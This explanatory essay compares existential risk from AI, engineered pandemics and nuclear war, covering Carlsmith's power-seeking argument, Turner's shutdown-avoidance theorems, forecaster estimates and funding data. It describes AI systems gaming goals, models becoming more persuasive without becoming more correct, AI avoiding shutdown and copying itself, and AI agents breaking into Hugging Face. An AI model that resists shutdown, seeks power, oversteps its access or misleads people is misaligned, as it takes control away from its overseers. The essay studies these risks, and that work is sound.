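Joe Carlsmith gives a philosophical argument that some AI systems will use such abilities harmfully. Thorstad (2026) sets out this argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before criticising it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans, and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects systems with the right goals to be much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the flawed ones will seek power over humans, and that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, which will be an existential catastrophe.

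Carlsmith's argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals might all seek money and power because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but he doesn't think it follows that an AI system would do anything to get it. Money would help him with his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument holds only if AI systems care so little about such things that they would permanently disempower humanity.

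People who fear this outcome point to systems that learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

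That answer shows that the model can recognise a bad plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when it had something to gain. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the argument mathematically in 2021. Their theorems show that, for most possible goals, it is better to keep options open. Suppose an AI system can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to the four states at random, shutting down gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time. A system that maximizes long-run reward would therefore avoid shutdown in three cases out of four.

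Thorstad's best objection adds another place to the example, called Dreamland, with 96 harmless states in which the system does things like count sheep. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland 96 per cent of the time, so by the same reasoning most systems would go there and harm nobody. If Turner's supporters reply that a clever system would see all 96 states as much the same, they can no longer learn much by counting states, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

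He also points out that developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, but shape them through training, however imperfectly. Similarly, most rearrangements of a decent person's values would make that person a criminal, but this doesn't mean that decent people only narrowly avoided a life of crime.

I think these objections show that the theorem doesn't prove the danger is real. They don't show that the danger is small, because a theorem about random goals can't be used to estimate how often real training goes badly wrong. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires only some systems to seek power. If 1,000 independently trained systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to take over, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try. That system would still have to succeed, and many systems are copies of one another, so their chances are not independent.

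The odds also depend on how carefully people develop AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could weaken safety practices and make a loss of control more likely. Their argument is about how governments and companies behave, so it could be true whatever the theorems show.

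### How the evidence differs in quality

Nuclear war has the best evidence of the three. Scientists can check parts of their models against large fires and known atmospheric physics, and they can name the measurements that would narrow their disagreement about soot. The evidence about what happens after famine begins is much weaker, and the models do not simulate extinction.

The evidence on engineered pandemics includes a randomised trial, which is a stronger method than a simulation, but the trial tested only a small, early part of the problem and used models that are already out of date. The reasons to expect some people to survive such a pandemic are sensible but mostly untested. For AI, experiments show that some of the worrying behaviour is real, but the claim that it could lead to human extinction rests on arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

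AI often ranks first among the three hazards, even though there is the least evidence about how it would kill everyone. Nuclear war is the best understood and looks the least likely to do so. Better experiments could greatly raise or lower the estimated risk from AI, while better soot models would mostly change the estimated number of deaths from nuclear war.

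## What forecasters and experts estimate

No model or experiment gives a probability that AI or an engineered virus will end humanity, so estimates rely on people's judgement. The best-known come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and from a forecasting tournament that 169 people joined in 2022. AI ranks first in both, but Ord's figure for it is 26 times that of the tournament's more sceptical group. Forecasters also disagree about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war ranks second.

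### Ord's table

Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years of 2020.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change, and all other harm to the environment | 1 in 1,000 for each of the two |
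| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

He warned readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. On that basis the ranges are:

Unaligned AI: 3.3% to 30%  
Engineered pandemics: 1.1% to 10%  
Nuclear war: 0.03% to 0.3%

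If Ord's estimates could be off by a factor of three, as he cautions, the ranges for AI and pandemics overlap, which leaves some doubt about which risk is larger, but nuclear war stays below both. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) suggests that a factor of three is too small for a subject like this, and that the figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If each could be ten times too high or too low, nuclear war might pose a 1 per cent risk and engineered pandemics only 0.33 per cent, so their order would be uncertain too.

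It's also unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord wrote mainly about an AI system that seizes control, but also mentioned a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. If his 1 in 10 estimate covers only the seizure of control, his total for AI should be higher, but if it covers all three, a programme that prevents such seizures would remove only part of that risk.

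The unforeseen and "other" human-made risks add up to 5.3 percentage points, more than the estimate for engineered pandemics. The "other" group includes permanent tyranny, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. A project can't target a hazard that nobody has thought of, so these estimates support broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed since he finished *The Precipice*. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because countries are on course to emit much less carbon than in the worst scenario researchers had used. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than people feared.

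He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026, which made an arms race likely. He had kept his original estimate low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to extinction. That reason gets weaker if the arsenals grow.

He saw no clear trend in the risks from pandemics and AI. COVID-19 exposed weak public health institutions, and governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, but scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. In AI, he worried about a race between the largest technology companies. He was somewhat reassured that the leading systems were language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about human values and don't have to be agents.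 Developers have since turned language models into agents, so this is less reassuring now.

Ord offered no new numbers, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest power of ten and none had changed much. The table is so coarse that the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war could double and the entry would still be 1 in 1,000.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the Institute report that the participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 80 experts. Some experts specialised in one hazard, and others studied existential risk in general. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then joined teams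 that discussed the questions and wrote up the best arguments for higher and lower forecasts. They could change their forecasts throughout.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accurate predictions, but a correct prediction of human extinction could not be rewarded because no one would survive to receive the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject poorly, since feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money was instead for things such as persuading other participants or predicting events that might come before an extinction.

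The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people with the most accurate guesses scored highest. Someone who believed AI posed a 5 per cent risk could still score well by correctly guessing that the typical superforecaster would say 0.4 per cent.

The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other people's forecasts, and in both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for AI was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.38 per cent among all superforecasters. But Rose Hadshar and the Institute point out that superforecasters did better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have spent a lot of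 time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect how well they know their colleagues.

### Where the estimates agree and differ

The tournament's figures below are median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. Each expert figure comes from specialists in the hazard it covers. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe over a slightly longer period.

| Hazard | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction | Ord, existential catastrophe |
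|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |

AI ranks first in every column. The experts and Ord put engineered pathogens second, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was 7.4 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

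The experts' estimates for AI and nuclear war are both seven to eight times the superforecasters', so the two groups nearly agree on how the hazards compare. The experts rate the risk from AI 5.5 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters rate it 5.1 times as high. A funder choosing between these two hazards would therefore get about the same answer from either group. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others too. Part of the disagreement may come from general pessimism or optimism, which affects the total risk estimate more than the ranking of hazards.

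Ord disagrees with the superforecasters about these ratios, although Hadshar and the Institute claim that he agrees. His figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, and that ratio is about twenty times the superforecasters' ratio. Different definitions explain some of the gap. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, which excludes a permanent AI takeover with millions of survivors.

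The row for engineered pathogens is the least reliable. The Institute's funders worried that discussing them in detail might spread dangerous information, so the organisers left the question out of the main tournament and asked it in a survey afterwards, without team debate. Participants did bring up bioweapons when discussing AI, and one team observed that humanity would survive even an extreme one if a single isolated tribe did. That might explain why the superforecasters' figure was so low, but not why they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause extinction, since remote communities would also help humanity survive a nuclear war.

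The order changes if we ask about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which the tournament called catastrophes. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

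The last column is only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any particular person's view. Either nuclear war or AI can rank first on the superforecasters' figures, depending on how much weight is given to deaths short of extinction. The experts ranked AI first on both measures, and put the chance of catastrophe at 12 per cent from AI and 8 per cent from nuclear war.

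The experts' estimate of the chance of nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their estimate for nuclear extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, and others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. Climate modellers have the same disagreement about soot.

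A wider set of estimates varies far more. Earlier forecasts of extinction or existential catastrophe from nuclear war over roughly a century run from 0.005 to 1.58 per cent, a roughly 300-fold range. For AI, published estimates run from 0.0005 per cent to Ord's 10 per cent, a 20,000-fold range. Someone could support almost any ranking by choosing one estimate from each list.

The choice between median and mean also affects the estimate. Suppose five equally credible forecasters put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 3 and 20 per cent. Their median is 0.4 per cent, but an expected-value calculation should use their mean, 4.7 per cent. The median stops one extreme answer from dominating the result, but it greatly understates the risk if that answer is right.

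### How long humanity will last

Williams and the Institute also describe forecasts about the distant future, which are relevant to whether existential risk should take priority over other causes. The superforecasters' median date for human extinction was the year 15,000, and the experts' was 6261.

These dates suggest that neither group expects humanity to be safe soon. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent. Their even chance of extinction by the year 15,000 implies an average risk of about 0.5 per cent a century after 2100. The experts' 6 per cent by 2100 and their date of 6261 imply a later average of about 1.5 per cent a century. In the examples based on Thorstad's model, reducing today's risk had enormous value only when the later risk fell to roughly 0.01 per cent.

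Medians can mislead here as well, because most of the expected future lies in a possibility that the superforecasters considered unlikely. The upper end of their 90 per cent range was the year 1,640,000. A one in twenty chance of lasting that long adds about 80,000 years to humanity's expected future, six times the period between now and their median date.

The organisers also asked participants how they would allocate $10,000 or 100 new researchers on top of existing work, and both groups gave AI the largest share. They then asked participants to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters gave the most to AI at first, but to nuclear war in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar and the Institute suggest that superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was underfunded at the margin.

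### Checking the forecasts in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than the educated members of the public in a comparison survey, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3 per cent of tournament participants.

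However, individual participants did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. But participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper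 than it did, and expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture over 30 times as much in 2024 as they did.

Superforecasters may also have underestimated the risk from AI. A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much their estimates depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median estimate of 0.225 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100, which rose to 1 per cent if they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Expecting faster progress would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but it would still be below the experts'. The two groups also disagreed about what such a system would do.

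The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of any long-range risk. The most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so accuracy did not help show whose extinction estimates to believe. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether a nuclear weapon has killed over 1,000 people, but a forecaster who is right about 2030 can still be wrong about 2100.

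### When sceptics and worriers talk

Participants argued for four months and could win money for being persuasive, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with people carefully weighing evidence. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no result would soon embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

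Several participants gave a more mundane explanation in the comments on the tournament's announcement. They had argued in written threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous people, and waited so long for replies that they forgot what the discussion was about. One had wanted to arrange calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Over the course of the project, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

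The two groups differed more about how quickly the world can change than about whether powerful AI is coming, which both thought about 90 per cent likely by 2100. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had often led to the extinction of others, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

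The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. For example, a worried person who starts at 25 per cent might think there is a one in five chance of some reassuring result. Learning of it would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent, and learning that it hadn't happened would raise it to 29.7 per cent:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best shared cruxes (questions whose answers could shift both groups' views) was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute still expected the answer to narrow the gap between the typical worried participant and the typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would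 sway them more than theory. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are closer to such demonstrations than anything available in 2023.

The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

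Some sceptics also thought the problem was important despite their low estimates. One regarded a 1 per cent risk as high, and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance.

### How the question changes the answer

Alongside the tournament, the organisers surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons was 1 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 was 0.001 per cent, a thousand times lower. The graduates probably saw some extra danger between 2030 and 2050, so they may have used 1 per cent to mean "very unlikely".

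An experiment with members of the public supports this reading. When the organisers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 2 per cent into 1 in 50 million. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in the comments on its announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Another commenter suspected that the odds format mattered less than the examples of very rare events that came with it.

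If the change of wording lowered every hazard's figure equally, the ranking would stay the same. But the case for putting existential risk ahead of other causes could become very weak or very strong depending on which format a pollster chose. The effect is probably weaker on superforecasters, who are used to working with small probabilities, and on the experts, most of whom had thought about these risks before. Nobody has established how much weaker, and an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change their estimates by a factor of 1,000, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters on AI.

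The graduates' other answers are another reason to treat their estimates with caution. They expected humanity to last until 2500 but only 9 billion more people to be born. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years. They probably guessed each number separately.

In polls, the public tends to rank nuclear war and climate change as the top threats, although Ord gives each only a hundredth of the existential risk he assigns to AI. People may be ranking threats by how much they worry about them or how much harm they could do, rather than by existential risk. One reader of the tournament's announcement had assumed that climate change would rank first because people hear about it every day.

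Expert estimates can also cover a different outcome from the one a ranking needs. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. A 2026 Delphi study drew on 272 experts, but its threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome was far below existential catastrophe, so its results can't be compared directly with Ord's. Estimates for the two outcomes can differ widely. The superforecasters, for example, gave 4 per cent for nuclear catastrophe but only 0.074 per cent for nuclear extinction.

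### Who the experts are

The tournament's experts were not a random sample of people who know about these hazards. The organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that included an endorsement from William MacAskill. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, and other people in effective altruism suggested that project's worried participants. People who already believe that AI threatens humanity have more reason to spend months studying the danger and to volunteer for a project about it.

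The groups were also small. Only 29 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts gave figures for extinction, so the nuclear experts' 0.55 per cent is the median of 13 answers. One commenter reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed might be unusually open to strange ideas.

Anchoring makes it harder to treat the estimates as independent. Ord's book is well known in effective altruism, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* warned soon after the book came out that people might rely too heavily on his numbers. If an expert read his estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI before settling on 3 per cent, the two figures together are weaker evidence than if two people had reached them separately. The superforecasters were less exposed to this, but they shared other habits, including a tendency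 to assume that the future will resemble the past.

Selection could affect the order of the hazards as well as the total. Effective altruists have paid particular attention to AI and engineered pathogens, which the experts and Ord also ranked highest. But the nuclear experts' estimate was more than five times Ord's, so they weren't simply copying him. A commenter proposed giving the same questions and the same amount of time to academics who work on neither forecasting nor existential risk. If these academics also ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war, effective altruism would be a less likely explanation for that part of the ranking.

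## Where money and effort go

Deciding which risk to reduce first depends on who already works on each one, as well as on how likely it is to end humanity, because the next dollar usually does more good where others have spent less. Spending estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on what the analyst counts, and they go out of date quickly. For example, donors expect to give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they did in 2025.

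### What donors and governments spend

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety. Their figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, comes next with an estimated $250 million, although by November it had not published a list of the grants. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

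*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter thought the estimate was too low because it left out dozens of organisations.

For biological risks, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports grants of $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 7 per cent of its $34 million, or roughly $2 million, to biosecurity in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Other donors fund biosecurity too, so these figures are a minimum.

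80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, with figures from about 2024, puts philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at $30 million to $35 million a year. It guesses that governments spend about $10 billion, but counts this as only $1 billion of well-aimed work, because most of the money goes to stopping terrorists and additional countries from getting nuclear weapons and little goes to preventing a large war between countries that already have them. It guesses that well-aimed spending on preventing pandemics is similar.

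Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| Hazard | Who pays or works | Yearly figure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Philanthropy | $566 million | 2025 | Manifund |
| AI | Philanthropy | $1.85 billion expected | 2026 | Manifund |
| AI | Governments | – | – | – |
| AI | Companies | – | – | – |
| AI | Staff | 1,100 | 2025 | *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* |
| Pandemics | Philanthropy | at least $67 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* |
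| Pandemics | Philanthropy | over $150 million by September | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Pandemics | Mainly governments | roughly $1 billion, well-aimed work only | about 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Pandemics | Companies | – | – | – |
| Pandemics | Staff | – | – | – |
| Nuclear war | Philanthropy | $30–35 million | about 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Nuclear war | Governments | $10 billion, or $1 billion of well-aimed work | about 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
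| Nuclear war | Companies | little | about 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Nuclear war | Staff | about 20,000 | about 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Asteroids | Everyone | – | – | – |

The missing asteroid budget is unlikely to affect the ranking. Even if every impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre across would end humanity, the risk this century would be about 1 in 120,000 on Ord's figures. If the risk from AI is only the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and doubling either budget would solve the same share of its problem, the next dollar should go to asteroids before AI only if the world spends less than about $1.2 million a year on them. Even if total spending on AI safety were $10 billion, that limit would rise only to about $22 million, which is far less than space agencies spend.

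### What counts as work on a hazard

Estimates of spending on nuclear risk range from roughly $35 million to $10 billion, a difference of about 300-fold. That equals about five points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, which is far too large to be a close call. The relevant programmes 80,000 Hours lists total less than $4 billion, so most of the $10 billion is a guess. The reduction to $1 billion is also a guess.

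Counting diplomacy could make the total larger still. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* pays for unofficial talks between major powers, which keep them in contact when official diplomacy has stopped. An analyst who counts these talks should arguably also count the official diplomacy they stand in for, though few diplomats spend most of their time on nuclear weapons.

Spending on pandemic prevention is hard to total because it is unclear how much ordinary public health work to include. A malaria clinic offers little protection against an engineered virus, but its nurses might be the first to notice a new disease. St Jules's figure for health in poor countries alone is $300 billion a year, about 4,500 times what the two donors in the table gave to biosecurity in 2025. If just 1 per cent of that $300 billion counted as pandemic work, it would add $3 billion, three times what 80,000 Hours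 guesses is spent on all well-aimed prevention.

AI companies' safety research raises a similar problem, because a company may use "safety" both for stopping a chatbot from insulting customers and for studying whether a model would resist being shut down. Only the second has much to do with extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. Reclassifying $100 million of its money as pandemic work would lower the 2026 total for AI by 5 per cent and raise the total for pandemics by two-thirds.

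These choices can reverse a ranking. The table below divides each hazard's risk by current spending, which assumes logarithmic returns. It first uses 2025 philanthropic spending for AI and pandemics and $35 million for nuclear war, then adds $1 billion of government spending for each hazard except AI.

| Comparison | Philanthropy only | With government money for pandemics and nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
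| AI and nuclear war, Ord's risks | AI ahead 6-fold | AI ahead 180-fold |
| AI and nuclear war, superforecasters' risks | Nuclear war ahead 3-fold | AI ahead 9-fold |
| AI and pandemics, Ord's risks | Pandemics ahead 3-fold | AI ahead 6-fold |
| AI and pandemics, superforecasters' risks | AI ahead 4-fold | AI ahead 70-fold |

Counting government money for the other hazards but not for AI makes AI look more neglected than it is. Leaving out all government money makes AI look less neglected than it is, because governments have worked on nuclear weapons and disease for much longer.

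Counting people instead of dollars also changes the result. With well-targeted government money included, work on nuclear war gets less than twice as much as AI safety donors gave in 2025, but it appears to have 18 times as many workers as AI safety. 80,000 Hours got its figure of 20,000 nuclear workers by dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000, so the figure is a spending guess converted into a number of workers. The three large nuclear nonprofits it names had about 70 staff in total.

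### Money that may make a hazard worse

Countries with nuclear weapons spend far more on the weapons than anybody spends on reducing the danger. *Premeditated* (2026), from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), puts total spending on the weapons at $119 billion in 2025, up 19 per cent in a year. The United States spent $69.2 billion of that. The figure for China, $13.5 billion, is less certain, because ICAN had no reliable public data and assumed that China spends 4 per cent of its military budget on nuclear weapons.

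ICAN thinks this money increases the risk, while supporters of deterrence believe the weapons prevent war. 80,000 Hours is unsure about the overall effect of modernising American weapons. It guesses that a proposed sea-launched nuclear missile would make war more likely, since a country under attack couldn't tell whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. But an expert told 80,000 Hours that the missile might help, because the United States could answer a small nuclear attack without using a larger weapon.

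Even if all the weapons money increases the risk, subtracting it from the $10 billion that governments spend on safety would give minus $109 billion, which makes no sense in a formula that divides by existing resources. It would also count the harm twice, because any estimate of nuclear risk already includes the danger from these weapons. And building a missile doesn't use up any of the good opportunities to reduce the risk.

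Harmful spending fits better elsewhere in the calculation. If governments build more dangerous weapons than forecasters expected, the risk estimate should go up. The spending can also create opportunities, since a campaign that stopped 1 per cent of it would prevent $1.2 billion of weapons work. But it creates opponents too, which is a reason to give disarmament campaigns a lower tractability score. The companies ICAN identified earned at least $38 billion from nuclear weapons in 2025, and they paid lobbyists in France and the United States more than $138 million, about four times what philanthropists spend on nuclear risk.

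The same approach works for AI. Spending on more capable systems may increase the risk, but it doesn't use up opportunities to make them safer. Safety work and capability work are harder to separate than treaties and missiles, though. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents, but it could also help a company sell the model sooner and pay for a more powerful one.

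### Donors leave nuclear policy and turn to AI

Philanthropists began leaving nuclear policy long before AI safety became popular. Persbo and Seyle (2025) report in *Reclaiming Relevance* that 75 foundations made international security grants in 1984 but only 25 did in 1994. After the Cold War, attention moved to terrorism and civil wars, and some funders thought arms control had stalled.

The MacArthur Foundation made roughly $550 million in nuclear grants over four decades, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Donors gave slightly more than that to AI safety in 2025 alone. The foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the field because its goals of ending production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating existing stocks by 2025 were no longer realistic. It made over $30 million in final grants between 2020 and 2023.

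Estimates differ on how much funding nuclear security lost when MacArthur withdrew. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* reports that the withdrawal halved the field's funding, while 80,000 Hours cites a fall from about $50 million to $35 million a year. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after counting new donors.

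The loss made nuclear work much more neglected only if governments don't do the same kind of work. If $1 billion of government money is a substitute for philanthropy, losing $15 million raises the value of the next dollar by only about 1.5 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if private donors pay for things governments won't. MacArthur's reason for leaving also matters. If donors abandon a field because they can't reach their goals, it may be neglected partly because progress is hard.

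A few donors have since returned. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that a group of funders planned to distribute $10.2 million over two years, which is close to Toma's gap. Longview, a member of the group, says the first round attracted nearly 500 applications. The funders found promising proposals totaling over $68 million and awarded $5.4 million, so the field seems short of money rather than ideas.

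Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, then $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation called Resolution, is more than four times what all philanthropists together give to reducing nuclear risk in a year.

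AI now accounts for about half of Coefficient's giving, up from about a third in 2025. Its biosecurity grants have grown almost as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to over $150 million in the first part of 2026. So Coefficient has shifted its giving towards existential risk without shifting much of it from pandemics to AI.

80,000 Hours also considers AI more pressing than nuclear risk, partly because it judges nuclear risk to be "probably less neglected". When it made that comparison, it cited philanthropic spending on AI of at least $50 million a year, but the total expected for 2026 is 37 times as large.

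Companies and governments also paid more attention in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds, to help analyse the attack. Manifund reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Two American government agencies are offering universities grants of about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI.

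Public institutions may find it hard to keep up. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

### Can AI risk still be called neglected?

AI is no longer neglected among donors who work on these three hazards. It receives about 90 per cent of the philanthropic money in the 2026 figures. Ord's rule of matching spending to risk would give it 74 per cent using his risk estimates and 82 per cent using the superforecasters'.

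If we include government money, with $1 billion each for pandemics and nuclear war, AI's share falls to about 46 per cent. Governments and companies would have to spend about $4.5 billion a year on AI safety to raise it to Ord's 74 per cent. Whether they already spend that much depends largely on how much of the companies' own safety research we count.

If returns are logarithmic, the threefold rise in philanthropy since 2025 means another dollar now does about a third as much good as it did then. To make up for that, AI would have to look three times as dangerous, or its risk would have to look three times as easy to reduce.

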